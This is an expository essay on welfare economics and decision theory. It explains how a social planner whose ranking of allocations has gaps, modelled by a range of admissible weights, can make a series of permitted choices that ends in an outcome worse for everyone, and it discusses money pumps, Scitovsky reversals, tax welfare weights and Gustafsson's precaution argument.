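# How a planner with an incomplete ranking of allocations can choose its way to an outcome worse for everyone

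## How a ranking of allocations comes to have gaps

In welfare economics and moral philosophy, a social planner is an imagined decision-maker that divides benefits among people and ranks the possible divisions, or allocations, by how good they are. Textbook planners have complete rankings, which means that for any two allocations, they judge either that one is better or that the two are equally good. A planner with an incomplete ranking leaves some pairs unranked, perhaps because it does not know how much one person's welfare should count against another's, or because the people it acts for disagree about that and it will not take a side. Many economists and philosophers defend incomplete rankings, but a planner that may choose either member of an unranked pair can make several such choices in a row and end up with an allocation that is worse for everyone than one it could have kept. Philosophers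 disagree about whether the ranking is at fault, the choices are, or neither is, and much of the dispute depends on what a gap in a ranking is.

### A range of weights

Suppose the planner answers for two groups of equal size. An allocation is then a pair of welfare levels (u1, u2), one for each group, and the planner compares allocations by a weighted sum:

w·u1 + (1 − w)·u2

Here w is the weight on group 1. A planner sure that both groups count equally would set w = 1/2, giving every allocation a single score. Our planner is less sure, so it accepts every w from 1/3 to 2/3. These are its admissible weights. It judges one allocation better than another if the first scores higher at every admissible weight, and two allocations equally good if their scores match at every admissible weight. It leaves every other pair unranked.

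Let A = (10, 5) and B = (5, 10). A scores 5 + 5w and B scores 10 − 5w, so A scores higher when w is above 1/2 and B scores higher when w is below it. Both kinds of weight are admissible, so A and B are unranked.

Because the score is linear in w, the planner need only check the two ends of the range. When a move benefits one group at the other's expense, the admissible weight least favourable to the gaining group multiplies its gain by 1/3 and the other group's loss by 2/3. The planner therefore judges the move an improvement only if the gain is more than twice the loss, and a worsening if the gain is less than half the loss. In between, there is a gap where the planner cannot rank the two allocations. Moving from A to B takes 5 from group 1 and gives 5 to group 2, so the gain equals the loss and the move is about as far inside the gap as it can be.

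Rankings of this kind go back to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that earlier work had dealt only with two extremes, in which people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. A range of weights represents the cases in between. The ranking is complete if the range is a single point. If the range includes every w strictly between 0 and 1, the planner can rank two allocations only when one Pareto-dominates the other, meaning that it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. With weights from 1/3 to 2/3, the planner accepts every Pareto judgement and makes many others. For example, it ranks A above (11, 1) because group 1 would gain only 1 from the move to (11, 1), while group 2 would lose 4.

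Gaps can come from disagreement about inequality aversion, that is, about how much extra priority the worse-off should have, as well as from uncertainty about how to compare two groups. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, start from this disagreement, with pandemic response and global environmental policy in mind. They argue that a partial ranking can still yield practical answers without full agreement. Preferences outside welfare can have the same structure. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them, and who neither favours nor disfavours giving up two oranges for four apples. Lederman reports that most decision theorists who work on incomplete preferences represent them by a set of utility functions.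 A set of admissible weights is a simple case of this.

### A gap is not a tie

It is tempting to say that a planner with nothing to choose between A and B must regard them as equally good. A small change to one of them tests this. Give each group half a unit more than it has under A, and call the result A+ = (10.5, 5.5). The scores at three admissible weights are:

| | w = 1/3 | w = 1/2 | w = 2/3 |
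|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 5) | 6.67 | 7.50 | 8.33 |
| A+ = (10.5, 5.5) | 7.17 | 8.00 | 8.83 |
| B = (5, 10) | 8.33 | 7.50 | 6.67 |

A+ beats A by half a point at every weight, but it does not beat B, which is still ahead whenever w is below 0.45. If A and B were equally good, any improvement on A would be better than B. A+ improves on A but is not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.

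Decision theorists say that an agent is indifferent between two options when it holds each to be at least as good as the other, and that it has a preferential gap, or just a gap, when it holds neither to be at least as good as the other. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) points out that these definitions alone leave little practical difference between the two attitudes. Gustafsson therefore distinguishes them by whether they can survive a small souring, which replaces an option with a version that is slightly worse in some respect and better in none. A gap can survive this change, but indifference cannot. Gustafsson adds, as a substantive assumption, that a gap that survives souring on one side also survives it on the other. The planner's gap survives souring on either side. If each group receives half a unit less under A, the result, (9.5, 4.5), is still unranked against B, and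 if each receives half a unit less under B, the soured B is still unranked against A.

This tolerance ends once an improvement to A gives each group more than 5/3 of a unit, because the improved allocation then ranks above B at every admissible weight. A narrower range of weights would lower that threshold, and a single weight would reduce it to zero.

In ordinary speech, people say "I'm indifferent" both when two things seem equal to them and when they lack a preference between them. *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) mostly avoids the word for that reason.

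### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use the same test to argue that some values cannot be fully ranked at all. Joseph Raz's well-known case has a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career does not seem better than the musical one either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the idea to a hint by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, while the name "small-improvement argument" comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. With the planner's letters in place of careers, its premises are:

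1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A+ is better than A, and A is exactly as good as B, then A+ is better than B.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 together imply that A and B are not equally good. With premise 1, it follows that A is neither better than B, nor worse than B, nor exactly as good as B.

Premise 4 is an instance of a principle that decision theorists call PI-transitivity (P for preference, I for indifference). In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh points out that the argument works equally well in reverse, an elementary logical point that the literature had almost entirely overlooked. If premises 1 to 3 are true and every pair stands in one of the three familiar relations, then A and B are equally good and premise 4 is false. A small-improvement case therefore shows that transitivity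 and completeness cannot both hold of these judgements, but it gives no reason to reject one rather than the other. Raleigh notes that one could also deny that a fully rational agent would make these judgements. Concluding that there are gaps therefore requires weighing the many independent arguments for and against each principle. Raleigh has a weak intuition in favour of transitivity.

A formal companion to this objection comes from van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*. They show that a small improvement is one of three changes that will do the job; a small worsening or a small neutral variant serves as well. Their example of a neutral variant is a music lover who rates two Bob Dylan concerts equally and ranks the second of them, but not the first, above a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*. For each kind of change they prove which principle is both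 necessary and sufficient for the conclusion that the original pair is unranked:

- For an improvement it is premise 4.
- For a worsening it is the mirror image of premise 4: whatever is exactly as good as A is better than anything A is better than.
- For a neutral variant it is the transitivity of "exactly as good as".

Van Hees and colleagues also consider a weaker conclusion, that there is a gap somewhere among the three options. This conclusion holds exactly when the ranking of the three is Suzumura consistent, meaning that if a chain of "at least as good as" steps leads from x to y, then y is not better than x. They show that no such case by itself rules out a complete ranking without cycles of strict betterness.

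That last ranking would tie A with B and B with A+, but still place A+ above A. It would compare every pair, and it would have no cycle of strict judgements because it makes only one. But A would then be at least as good as B, which is at least as good as A+, which is better than A, and that breaks Suzumura consistency. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that these cases may threaten rational choice only if the ranking is complete, a result they call somewhat surprising. They base this partly on the claim that an agent with a Suzumura-consistent ranking cannot be money-pumped, meaning led through a series of offers to a worse version of something it could have kept for free. This seems too quick, because Suzumura consistency restricts chains of "at least as good as" judgements, and an agent makes no such judgement across a gap. The condition therefore does not stop an agent from choosing its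 way across one gap after another.

I think Raleigh's objection matters less for the planner than for Raz's careers example, at least on the arithmetic alone, because the planner derives premises 1 to 3 from its weights and needs no intuition about hard cases.

Its definition of "exactly as good" (the same score at every admissible weight) also makes premise 4 true automatically. Someone who prefers completeness can still reject that definition and count every pair without a winner as a tie. But then the planner could no longer substitute one tied allocation for the other in further comparisons, which is the main use of judging two allocations equally good.

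### Four readings of an unranked pair

Suppose the planner does leave A and B unranked. Philosophers disagree about what this amounts to.

The simplest reading is that A and B are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them and there is nothing more to find out. Chang thinks this conclusion is premature because there is a fourth relation, parity, which holds between comparable things when neither is better and they are not equal. Chang's argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo using an imagined line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. If one small step cannot turn comparability into incomparability, Mozart is comparable with all of them, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and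 Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with", much as the old puzzle of the heap relies on the vagueness of "heap".

Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, fits the planner's situation fairly well. On this account, one thing is better than another if preferring it is rationally required, and two things are on a par if preferring either is rationally permissible. If each admissible weight represents one permissible set of preferences, then A and B are on a par.

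John Broome holds instead that such cases are cases of vagueness. "Better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and in those cases it is neither true nor false that A is better than B. Each admissible weight is then one acceptable way of making "better" precise. Broome's argument rests on a "collapsing principle" about comparatives, which has drawn many counterexamples. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* concludes that the principle is either false or empty. But Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness view without the principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about these cases.

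The remaining reading is that the planner is ignorant of the correct weight, which lies somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A planner that can assign probabilities to the weights can average over them, and because the score is linear in w, only the mean weight matters. If the mean is 1/2, A and B tie at 7.5 and A+ beats B by 8 to 7.5, so the gap closes. The gap remains only if the planner has no probabilities it is willing to use.

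Bales, Cohen and Handfield treat parity and incomparability alike. For a planner this is mostly harmless, since on both readings the gap remains after small changes to the allocations. The two readings differ on whether the planner may choose at all.

### Choosing when nothing is best

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option. It is maximal if no other available option is better. Suppose the planner must choose among A, B and (11, 1). A is better than (11, 1), so (11, 1) is not maximal. Neither A nor B is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other, but both are maximal. When a ranking is complete and transitive, the same options are optimal and maximal, so the distinction is easy to overlook.

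Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that maximality is enough for a reasoned choice. Sen imagines Ashraf, who can prevent either the destruction of the historic city of Nineveh or the killing of a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may reason as far as possible and still not rank the two. Sen calls this incompleteness "assertive" when it is the conclusion of the reasoning, and "tentative" when more information or thought might remove it. In either case, Ashraf has good reason to choose one of the two over anything worse than both, just as Buridan's ass, stuck between two haystacks, does better to eat from either than to starve. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives a further reason to accept maximality, which is that people may have to choose even when they haven't finished judging the options.

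Gustafsson states Sen's principle as the Maximization Rule, which permits choosing an option if and only if no available option is strictly preferred to it. Chang rejects the rule for incomparable options, arguing that only a positive relation between options can justify a choice. On this view, the planner may choose either A or B if they are on a par, but has no justification for choosing either if they are incomparable. This is a difficulty for a planner that must choose by a deadline. By contrast, Sen's rule always permits at least one option, provided that the options are finite in number and strict preferences contain no cycles.

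Many planners choose more than once. Decision theorists draw a series of choices as a decision tree, in which each point of choice is a node and each branch leads to another node or to a final outcome. Suppose that at node 1 the planner either keeps A or gives it up. If it gives A up, it reaches node 2, where it takes either B or (6, 9). A plan specifies a choice at every node the planner could reach by following it. This tree has three plans: keep A, give up A and take B, or give up A and take (6, 9). A planner that knows the tree in advance can compare the outcomes of all three before it chooses.

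The planner can also apply the Maximization Rule node by node, considering only the allocations still available at each node. At node 2 it compares B with (6, 9) but not with A. The rule excludes a Pareto-dominated allocation only while the allocation that dominates it is still available. The planner can therefore follow the rule in choosing B over A and then (6, 9) over B, even though A Pareto-dominates (6, 9).

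## How permitted steps lead to an allocation worse for everyone

A = (10, 5) does not Pareto-dominate (6, 9), because group 2 gets 9 under (6, 9) and only 5 under A. For both groups to end up worse off than under A, the two-node tree needs a different last offer. A− = (9.5, 4.5) works because it gives each group half a unit less than A. The planner starts with A and may switch to B = (5, 10). If it does, it may then switch from B to A−.

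### Replacement

A and B are unranked, and taking half a unit from each group in A is not enough to rank B above the result, A−, so B and A− are unranked too. The Maximization Rule therefore permits switching from A to B and then from B to A−. A planner that makes both switches leaves each group with half a unit less than it had in A.

A planner with a single fixed weight would have refused at least one of the two switches, because B scores at least as high as A only if w is 0.5 or less, and A− scores at least as high as B only if w is 0.55 or more.

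There is a limit to how much the planner can lose in this way. Suppose the last offer is (10 − c, 5 − c), where c is the loss to each group. It scores 5 + 5w − c and B scores 10 − 5w, so its lead over B is:

10w − 5 − c

At w = 1/3, the lead is negative for any loss. At w = 2/3, it is 5/3 − c, which is positive when c is below 5/3. B and the soured A are therefore unranked for losses below 5/3, and B is better for losses above it. If the planner narrows its weights to 0.45–0.55, the lead at the top of the range is 0.5 − c, so the two are unranked only for losses below 0.5.

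But this limits only the loss per cycle, not the number of cycles. Suppose that after reaching (9.5, 4.5) the planner may switch to (4.5, 9.5), then to (9, 4), then to (4, 9), and so on. Every switch is between unranked allocations. After twenty switches in all, the planner holds (5, 0), so group 1 has half of what it started with and group 2 has nothing. A narrower range of weights slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With weights from 0.45 to 0.55 and a loss of a quarter of a unit per cycle, the planner reaches (5, 0) after forty switches.

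The long decline requires both alternatives to get worse together, which could happen if every second switch used up resources that both groups share. If B stayed at (5, 10), the planner could pass through (9.5, 4.5), (9, 4) and (8.5, 3.5), returning to B each time. It would then refuse (8, 3), which is two units below A for each group, and stop at B, which is not worse than A.

A similar chain arises in population ethics. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, starts with n people who all have welfare u. A planner removes one person, adds that person back with slightly more welfare, and then does the same for everyone else. Each step changes only whether one person exists, and one might well judge that existing is neither better nor worse for that person than not existing. If the planner counts each step as a tie, and ties are transitive, it must count the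 last state as exactly as good as the first, even though everyone is better off in the last. Sakamoto concludes that no ranking can count such steps as ties, keep ties transitive, and satisfy the principle that what is better for everyone is better. A planner that treats each step as a gap in its ranking avoids the contradiction, because gaps need not be transitive. But it may still follow the chain backwards, one permitted step at a time, until everyone is worse off.

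The planner's chance of losing depends on how it picks between unranked allocations, which the Maximization Rule does not specify. A planner that flips a fair coin at both nodes of the short tree keeps A half the time, stops at B a quarter of the time, and ends at A− a quarter of the time. In the chain of twenty switches, a planner that flips coins has less than one chance in a million of reaching (5, 0) if one refusal ends the offers. If each offer stays open until the planner takes it, the planner is practically certain to reach it, after forty flips on average.

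### Accumulation

A planner can also reach an outcome worse for everyone without giving anything up. Suppose it makes two grants whose benefits add up. It chooses between (3, 0) and (0, 2) for the first, and between (2, 0) and (0, 3) for the second. If it can't rank the options in either pair, it may choose (0, 2) and then (2, 0), for a total of (2, 2), when (3, 0) and (0, 3) would have given (3, 3).

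In the first choice, (3, 0) scores 3w and (0, 2) scores 2(1 − w), so (3, 0) is ahead when w is above 0.4. In the second, (2, 0) is ahead when w is above 0.6. Both thresholds lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so both pairs are unranked, and the planner may end with any of four totals:

| First grant | Second grant | Total | Weights that support both picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (5, 0) | 0.6 or more |
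| (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 3) | (0, 5) | 0.4 or less |
| (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | none |

The planner gave 2 to group 2 when it could have given 3 to group 1, and then gave 2 to group 1 when it could have given 3 to group 2. The total is (2, 2), which is worse for both groups than the (3, 3) it could have reached. Each choice is defensible under some weighting of the two groups, but any weighting that supports one choice counts against the other.

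Remembering the first grant does not help the planner. Once (0, 2) has been granted, (3, 3) is no longer available, and the second choice is between totals of (2, 2) and (0, 5). Adding the same benefit to both options leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the totals are unranked just as the grants were.

Narrowing the weights to 0.45–0.55 would prevent this particular loss, because (3, 0) would then be better in the first choice and (0, 3) in the second. But the problem returns when the options are closer in value. Suppose the planner chooses between (11, 0) and (0, 10), and then between (10, 0) and (0, 11). The thresholds are about 0.476 and 0.524, both inside the narrower range, so the planner may end with (10, 10) when it could have had (11, 11). This wastes an eleventh of the better total, compared with a third in the earlier example.

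### Why one fixed weight prevents the loss

Both examples depend on the planner choosing as if its weight had changed between choices. A planner that keeps to one weight w, strictly between 0 and 1, cannot end with a dominated total.

To prove this, suppose the planner faces a series of menus, no choice affects a later menu, and it picks from each menu an option with the highest score at w. Call the total of its picks X. If another series of picks, one from each menu, had a total Y that Pareto-dominated X, then Y would score higher than X, because both groups have positive weight. But the score of a total is the sum of the scores of its parts, and no option in any menu scored higher than the one the planner picked. Y therefore cannot score higher than X, so no such Y exists.

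The same reasoning applies to replacement. If a planner switches only when the new allocation scores at least as high as the one it holds, its score never falls. Its final allocation scores at least as high as every allocation it has held or turned down, so none of them can dominate it. At w = 1/2, for example, A and B both score 7.5, so the planner may switch from A to B, but it will refuse to switch from B to A− because A− scores 7.

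The result holds for any weight, even one outside the admissible range, as long as both groups count. If one group had no weight, the planner could choose (3, 0) over (3, 2), because the two would tie. If earlier choices affect later menus, choosing the highest score at each stage may rule out a better outcome, so the planner has to apply its weight to whole plans instead.

When a planner has only a few separate options, an undominated total can fail to be the best at any fixed weight. Suppose the planner has a single choice among (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 2). Neither of the other options dominates (2, 2), yet it scores 2 at every weight, while one of the others always scores at least 2.5. So a planner can avoid dominated outcomes without maximizing the score at any fixed weight.

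The answer changes when menus are convex, meaning that the planner can also choose any mixture of two options. It could then split the resources to get (2.5, 2.5), which dominates (2, 2). As Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) set out in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, when the set of possible welfare levels is closed and convex, every undominated point has the highest score for some set of weights, but some of those weights may have to be zero. For example, if the possible pairs are those with u1² + u2² no greater than 1, the point (1, 0) is undominated, but if group 2 has any positive weight, a nearby point on the circle with u2 above zero scores higher.

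Strictly positive weights are enough to reach every undominated point if the set has flat sides, as it does when a planner mixes finitely many options. For the general case, Che and colleagues prove that a point is undominated exactly when the planner can reach it by maximizing in rounds. The planner starts with weights that may include zeros, keeps only the highest-scoring points, applies new weights to those, and finishes with weights that are all positive.

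How much a planner gives up by adopting a fixed weight therefore depends on convexity. If it can mix its options freely and the resulting sets have flat sides, every undominated total is one that some fixed positive weight would have produced. If its options are few and indivisible, a fixed weight rules out some undominated totals, such as (2, 2) in the single choice above.

### Forcing, non-forcing and plain bad luck

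The offers that lead from A to B to A− form a money pump. Gustafsson defines a forcing money pump as one in which rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. In a non-forcing pump, every step is rationally permitted, but at least one is not required.

Cyclic preferences are the classic example of strong pressure. Gustafsson retells a 1955 story in which a new professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean offers one swap after another for $20 each, and after three swaps the professor has the original contract and $60 less. Someone who judges each offer in isolation has to accept every swap, because each one gives them something they strictly prefer, but they can do better if they foresee the whole series.

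The planner, by contrast, strictly prefers neither B to A nor A− to B. It may refuse to swap at either node, so this pump is non-forcing. Gustafsson points out that non-forcing pumps are poor schemes for an exploiter, who may end up having only traded B for A. A four-node tree can serve as a forcing pump against gaps in a ranking, but it requires further assumptions about how the agent takes its own later choices into account.

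In another non-forcing pump, which Gustafsson takes from Hammond, the planner has no safe first choice. It first chooses between two menus, one containing A− and B and the other containing A and B−, where B− = (4.5, 9.5). Whichever menu it picks, it may then choose a soured allocation whose unsoured version was in the other menu. If it flips a coin at each node, it ends with a dominated allocation half the time, compared with a quarter of the time in the simpler tree.

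This can happen without an exploiter, and the half-unit that the planner loses need not go to anyone. The loss depends on the order of the offers, and a bad order can arise by chance as easily as by an exploiter's design. If the planner hears about A− while it still holds A, it refuses, because A is better. If it then hears about B, it may accept or refuse, and either way it ends with an undominated allocation. But if it hears about B first, it may trade A for B and then B for A−. In the example of the two grants, the order doesn't matter, and two offices could produce the total of (2, 2) on the same afternoon without speaking to each other.

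Gustafsson holds that a pump is evidence of irrationality only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance, because anyone can lose to an opponent who knows more. If the planner switched to B without knowing that A− would come next, its loss may be bad luck. The puzzle is that even a planner with advance knowledge of the whole tree can end at A− without breaking the Maximization Rule at any node.

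### Reversals in cost-benefit analysis and tax policy

Economists faced a related problem when they tried to rank policies without weighing one person's welfare against another's. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky noticed that a change can pass the test and, once it has been made, so can its reversal.

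*Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) gives an example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Two people both prefer one unit each of two goods, X and Y, to two units of either. Before a project, Mr. 1 has two units of X and Ms. 2 has one unit of Y. After it, Mr. 1 has one unit of X and Ms. 2 has two units of Y. The project passes the test because Ms. 2 could then give Mr. 1 a unit of Y, which would leave him better off than before the project and her no worse off. But cancelling the project also passes, because Mr. 1 could then give Ms. 2 a unit of X, which would leave her better off than under the project and him no worse off. A planner that followed the test would switch back and forth forever, paying any switching costs each time.

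Just and colleagues think that critics have exaggerated this problem. They show that when production possibilities are fixed, a reversal requires an inferior good, meaning one that people want less of as they get richer. When technology changes, a reversal requires that the new technology be better at producing some combinations of goods and worse at producing others. Reversals also disappear if the winners actually compensate the losers, or if each state already makes the best use of its resources. In that last case, the test approves neither move, so it leaves the two states unranked.

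Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a move only if it passes the test and the reverse move fails. This prevents reversals between two states, but Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, showed that the criterion is not transitive, so applying it consistently can still lead to inconsistent judgements among three or more states.

A more recent case comes from *Generalized Social Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (Saez and Stantcheva, 2016), which proposed judging small tax reforms by adding up people's gains and losses, using weights that can reflect fairness as well as need. For instance, a person's weight might rise with the tax they already pay, so the weights change whenever the policy does. Under this approach, the government does not maximize an overall objective.

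Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, illustrates the problem with three equal groups of taxpayers, who live on the East Coast, in the Interior and on the West Coast. Under policy P, each East Coast resident pays a lump sum of 1/2, each Interior resident pays nothing, and each West Coast resident pays 1/4. Policy Q swaps the tax treatment of the East Coast and the Interior. Those who pay nothing face a marginal tax rate of 100 percent and so earn nothing, which leaves them as well off as if they had worked and paid 1/2. Everyone is therefore indifferent between P and Q, and the two policies raise the same revenue.

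A small transfer from the East Coast to the West Coast makes things worse under P, because East Coast residents already pay more tax and so have more weight. Under Q they pay less, so the same transfer is an improvement. Everyone is also indifferent between P with the transfer and Q with the transfer. Q is therefore worse than Q with the transfer, which is exactly as good as P with the transfer. But P with the transfer is worse than P, which is exactly as good as Q.

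Sher proves that, in a broad class of tax models, weights produce such cycles unless they are structurally utilitarian, meaning that a person's weight depends only on that person's marginal utility of consumption. Any policy the method counts as locally optimal is still locally Pareto optimal, so the fault appears only when one combines several judgements.

As in the tax example, the planner's fault appears only over a series of choices. The judgements produced by the tax weights fit no transitive ranking, complete or incomplete, so the problem there lies in the judgements themselves. The planner's ranking, "higher at every admissible weight", is transitive and never produces a cycle. Its trouble comes from the pairs of allocations it leaves unranked.

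### Separate votes and separate budgets

The closest match to the two grants is an election example in Benoît and Kornhauser's *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (2009). Three voters elect a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief, choosing between an A candidate and a B candidate for each post. Voter 1 prefers the B candidate for sheriff and the A candidates for the other posts. Voter 2 prefers the B candidate only for judge, and voter 3 only for fire chief. All three A candidates win by two votes to one. But suppose each voter cares so much about the post where they prefer B that winning it outweighs losing the other two. Then all three voters would rather have had the three B candidates.

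Each voter's preference about one post in the example is the same whoever fills the others, so the result doesn't depend on how the officials work together. It arises because the ballots don't record how much each post matters to each voter. Benoît and Kornhauser prove that with three or more seats, or with two seats and at least three candidates for one of them, the only seat-by-seat method that never elects a dominated assembly is a dictatorship. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, reach a similar result for referendums that treat all voters alike. The one exception is when an odd number of voters decide exactly two proposals, in which case majority voting never selects a dominated outcome.

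A dictatorship succeeds for the same reason a fixed weight does, because one ranking governs every choice. The planner's task is easier than choosing from voters' ballots, since the planner knows how much each group gains and can keep to a weight that counts both groups.

Public spending on safety looks like a large real case. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compared 587 measures used or proposed in the United States. The median cost of saving a year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for the control of toxins. In a 1997 summary for the think tank NCPA, Tengs described work with John Graham on 185 of the measures. They estimated that the country was spending about $21.4 billion a year to save 592,000 years of life, and that the same money could have saved 1,230,000.

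The arithmetic is the same as for the two grants, with money and years of life in place of the two groups. One programme pays $5.4 million per year of life saved by controlling emissions at phosphorus plants, while another leaves some newborns without sickle cell screening that would cost $236 per year of life saved. No single exchange rate between money and years of life could justify both decisions.

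The figures are doubtful, however. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the smaller study had never taken effect, and that Tengs and Graham must have treated at least 59 of those as at least partly in effect. Money that was not being spent on these measures could not be redirected to others. Tengs replied that, according to experts they had interviewed, firms might have adopted some of the controls without a rule, which Heinzerling considers implausible for measures this expensive. Heinzerling also objects that the study counts only lives saved and ignores the other benefits of regulation.

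Even with perfect figures, the better budget would dominate the old one only in money and total years of life saved. It would not be better for everyone, because workers at the phosphorus plants would lose a little protection so that newborns could gain a great deal.

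## The case for completing the ranking

Gustafsson concedes that the two switches from A to B to A− make a poor exploitation scheme, because the planner may stop at B. To show that gaps in the ranking are irrational, Gustafsson therefore looks for a series of offers in which a rational planner with gaps has to lose. Gustafsson first defends a rule of caution that protects the planner in the short tree, then describes a longer tree in which following the same rule leaves each group half a unit worse off.

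### The precaution principle

In the short tree, the precaution principle requires the planner to keep A rather than move on to the choice between B and A−. Moving on might leave the planner with A−, which is worse than A, and cannot leave it with anything better than A. In general, an agent that knows the tree should not give up an option to reach a choice between a soured version of that option and something it does not prefer to the soured version.

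Gustafsson derives the principle from four premises:

- **Irrationality of Single Sourings:** giving up A and then choosing A− is an irrational series of choices.
- **Rational Decomposition:** if an agent's preferences and beliefs are not irrational, any irrational series of choices contains at least one irrational choice.
- **Decision-Tree Separability:** whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open.
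- **Future-Choice Independence:** whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact chooses later.

Suppose a planner with rational preferences and beliefs moves on and then takes A−. By the first two premises, at least one of its two choices was irrational. The second was not, because A was no longer available and B was no better than A−, so the first must have been. By the last premise, moving on would have been just as irrational if the planner had then taken B, so it should not have moved on, whatever it was going to choose next.

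Philosophers dispute the premises about past and future choices, but if those premises are true, a planner with an incomplete ranking can avoid the worse outcome in the short tree by keeping A.

Gustafsson also offers a broader rule, precautionary backward induction, and supports it with an argument he calls slightly less conclusive. The agent works back from the end of the tree and lists the outcomes each option could lead to through choices that are not irrational. The agent rejects an option if at least one of its outcomes is worse than some outcome of the alternative, and no outcome of the alternative is worse than any outcome of the option. This rule also requires the planner to keep A in the short tree.

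### The Precaution Money Pump

The longer tree has four nodes. The planner starts with A and receives up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series.

| Node | If the planner accepts | If the planner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− = (9.5, 4.5) | goes to node 2 |
| 2 | A−− = (9, 4) | goes to node 3 |
| 3 | B = (5, 10) | goes to node 4 |
| 4 | B− = (4.5, 9.5) | keeps A = (10, 5) |

A planner that refuses everything keeps A. To see why precaution forbids this, start at the last node and work back.

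At node 4 the planner chooses between A and B−. A scores higher when w is above 0.45 and B− scores higher when w is below 0.45, so the two are unranked and neither choice is irrational.

At node 3 the planner can have B for certain. If it refuses, it may end up with B−, a worse version of B, or with A, which is not better than B−. The precaution principle covers this situation, so the planner must accept B.

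At node 2, a planner that foresees this is in effect choosing between A−− and B. A−− scores higher when w is above 0.6. Since 0.6 is inside the admissible range, A−− and B are also unranked, and the planner might choose either.

At node 1 the planner can have A− for certain. If it refuses, it may end up with A−−, a soured version of A−, or with B, which is not better than A−−. Precaution applies again, so the planner must accept A−. It gives up half a unit per group at the first opportunity, although it could have kept A by turning down every offer.

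This reasoning depends on what the planner would do at nodes that a rational planner never reaches. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) object that ordinary backward induction implausibly assumes an agent would still act rationally, and still trust itself to do so, at a node it could reach only by acting irrationally.

Gustafsson gets round the difficulty in three steps, assuming only that the planner stays rational at nodes it can reach rationally:

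1. Suppose the planner could rationally reach nodes 2, 3 and 4. It would then have been rational to refuse B at node 3, which precaution forbids. So it cannot rationally reach all three.
2. Suppose it could rationally reach nodes 2 and 3. It would accept B at node 3, so node 2 would offer a choice between A−− and B, and precaution would forbid refusing A− at node 1. So it cannot rationally reach both of these either.
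3. Suppose it could rationally reach node 2. Refusing there would have to be irrational, so it would take A−−. But A− is better than A−−, so it should have accepted A− at node 1.

The planner therefore cannot rationally turn down the first offer. The loss in this tree could be larger than half a unit. Since A−− must stay unranked against B, it can lie up to 5/3 of a unit below A for each group, and A− can lie anywhere between A and A−−. Gustafsson adds that repeated rounds could make the pump ruinous. The agent would first choose between paying a large sum and facing a long run of such trees with gradually smaller payments, and the gaps in its ranking would have to remain despite all those small differences.

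### Does every gap tolerate souring?

The pump works only if the gap between A and B survives souring either option. A, A− and A−− must all be unranked against B, and B− must be unranked against A. Gustafsson assumes that if a gap survives souring one option, it also survives souring the other. This assumption rests on the idea that an agent with a gap is perplexed about how the two options compare, and that this perplexity should be symmetrical.

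The assumption fails for some pairs under the planner's own rule. One such pair is A and C = (8, 9). C scores 9 − w and A scores 5 + 5w, so C is ahead at every admissible weight except 2/3, where both score 8.33. Because of that tie, the planner leaves A and C unranked. If each group then loses half a unit under C, the pair stays unranked, because A is now ahead at 2/3 while C is still ahead at 1/3. But if either group instead loses any amount under A, C is ahead at every admissible weight and the planner ranks C above A.

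This happens only at the edge of the range. The planner could remove such cases by counting C as better when it scores at least as high at every admissible weight and higher at some. Each allocation in a pair that remained unranked would then score higher than the other at some weight, so a small enough loss to either would leave the pair unranked.

The edge cases don't protect a planner that keeps the stricter rule either. For any range wider than a single point, there are pairs of allocations where one is better in part of the range and the other is better in the rest. Such a pair stays unranked if either allocation is made slightly worse, and one such pair is enough for the pump to work.

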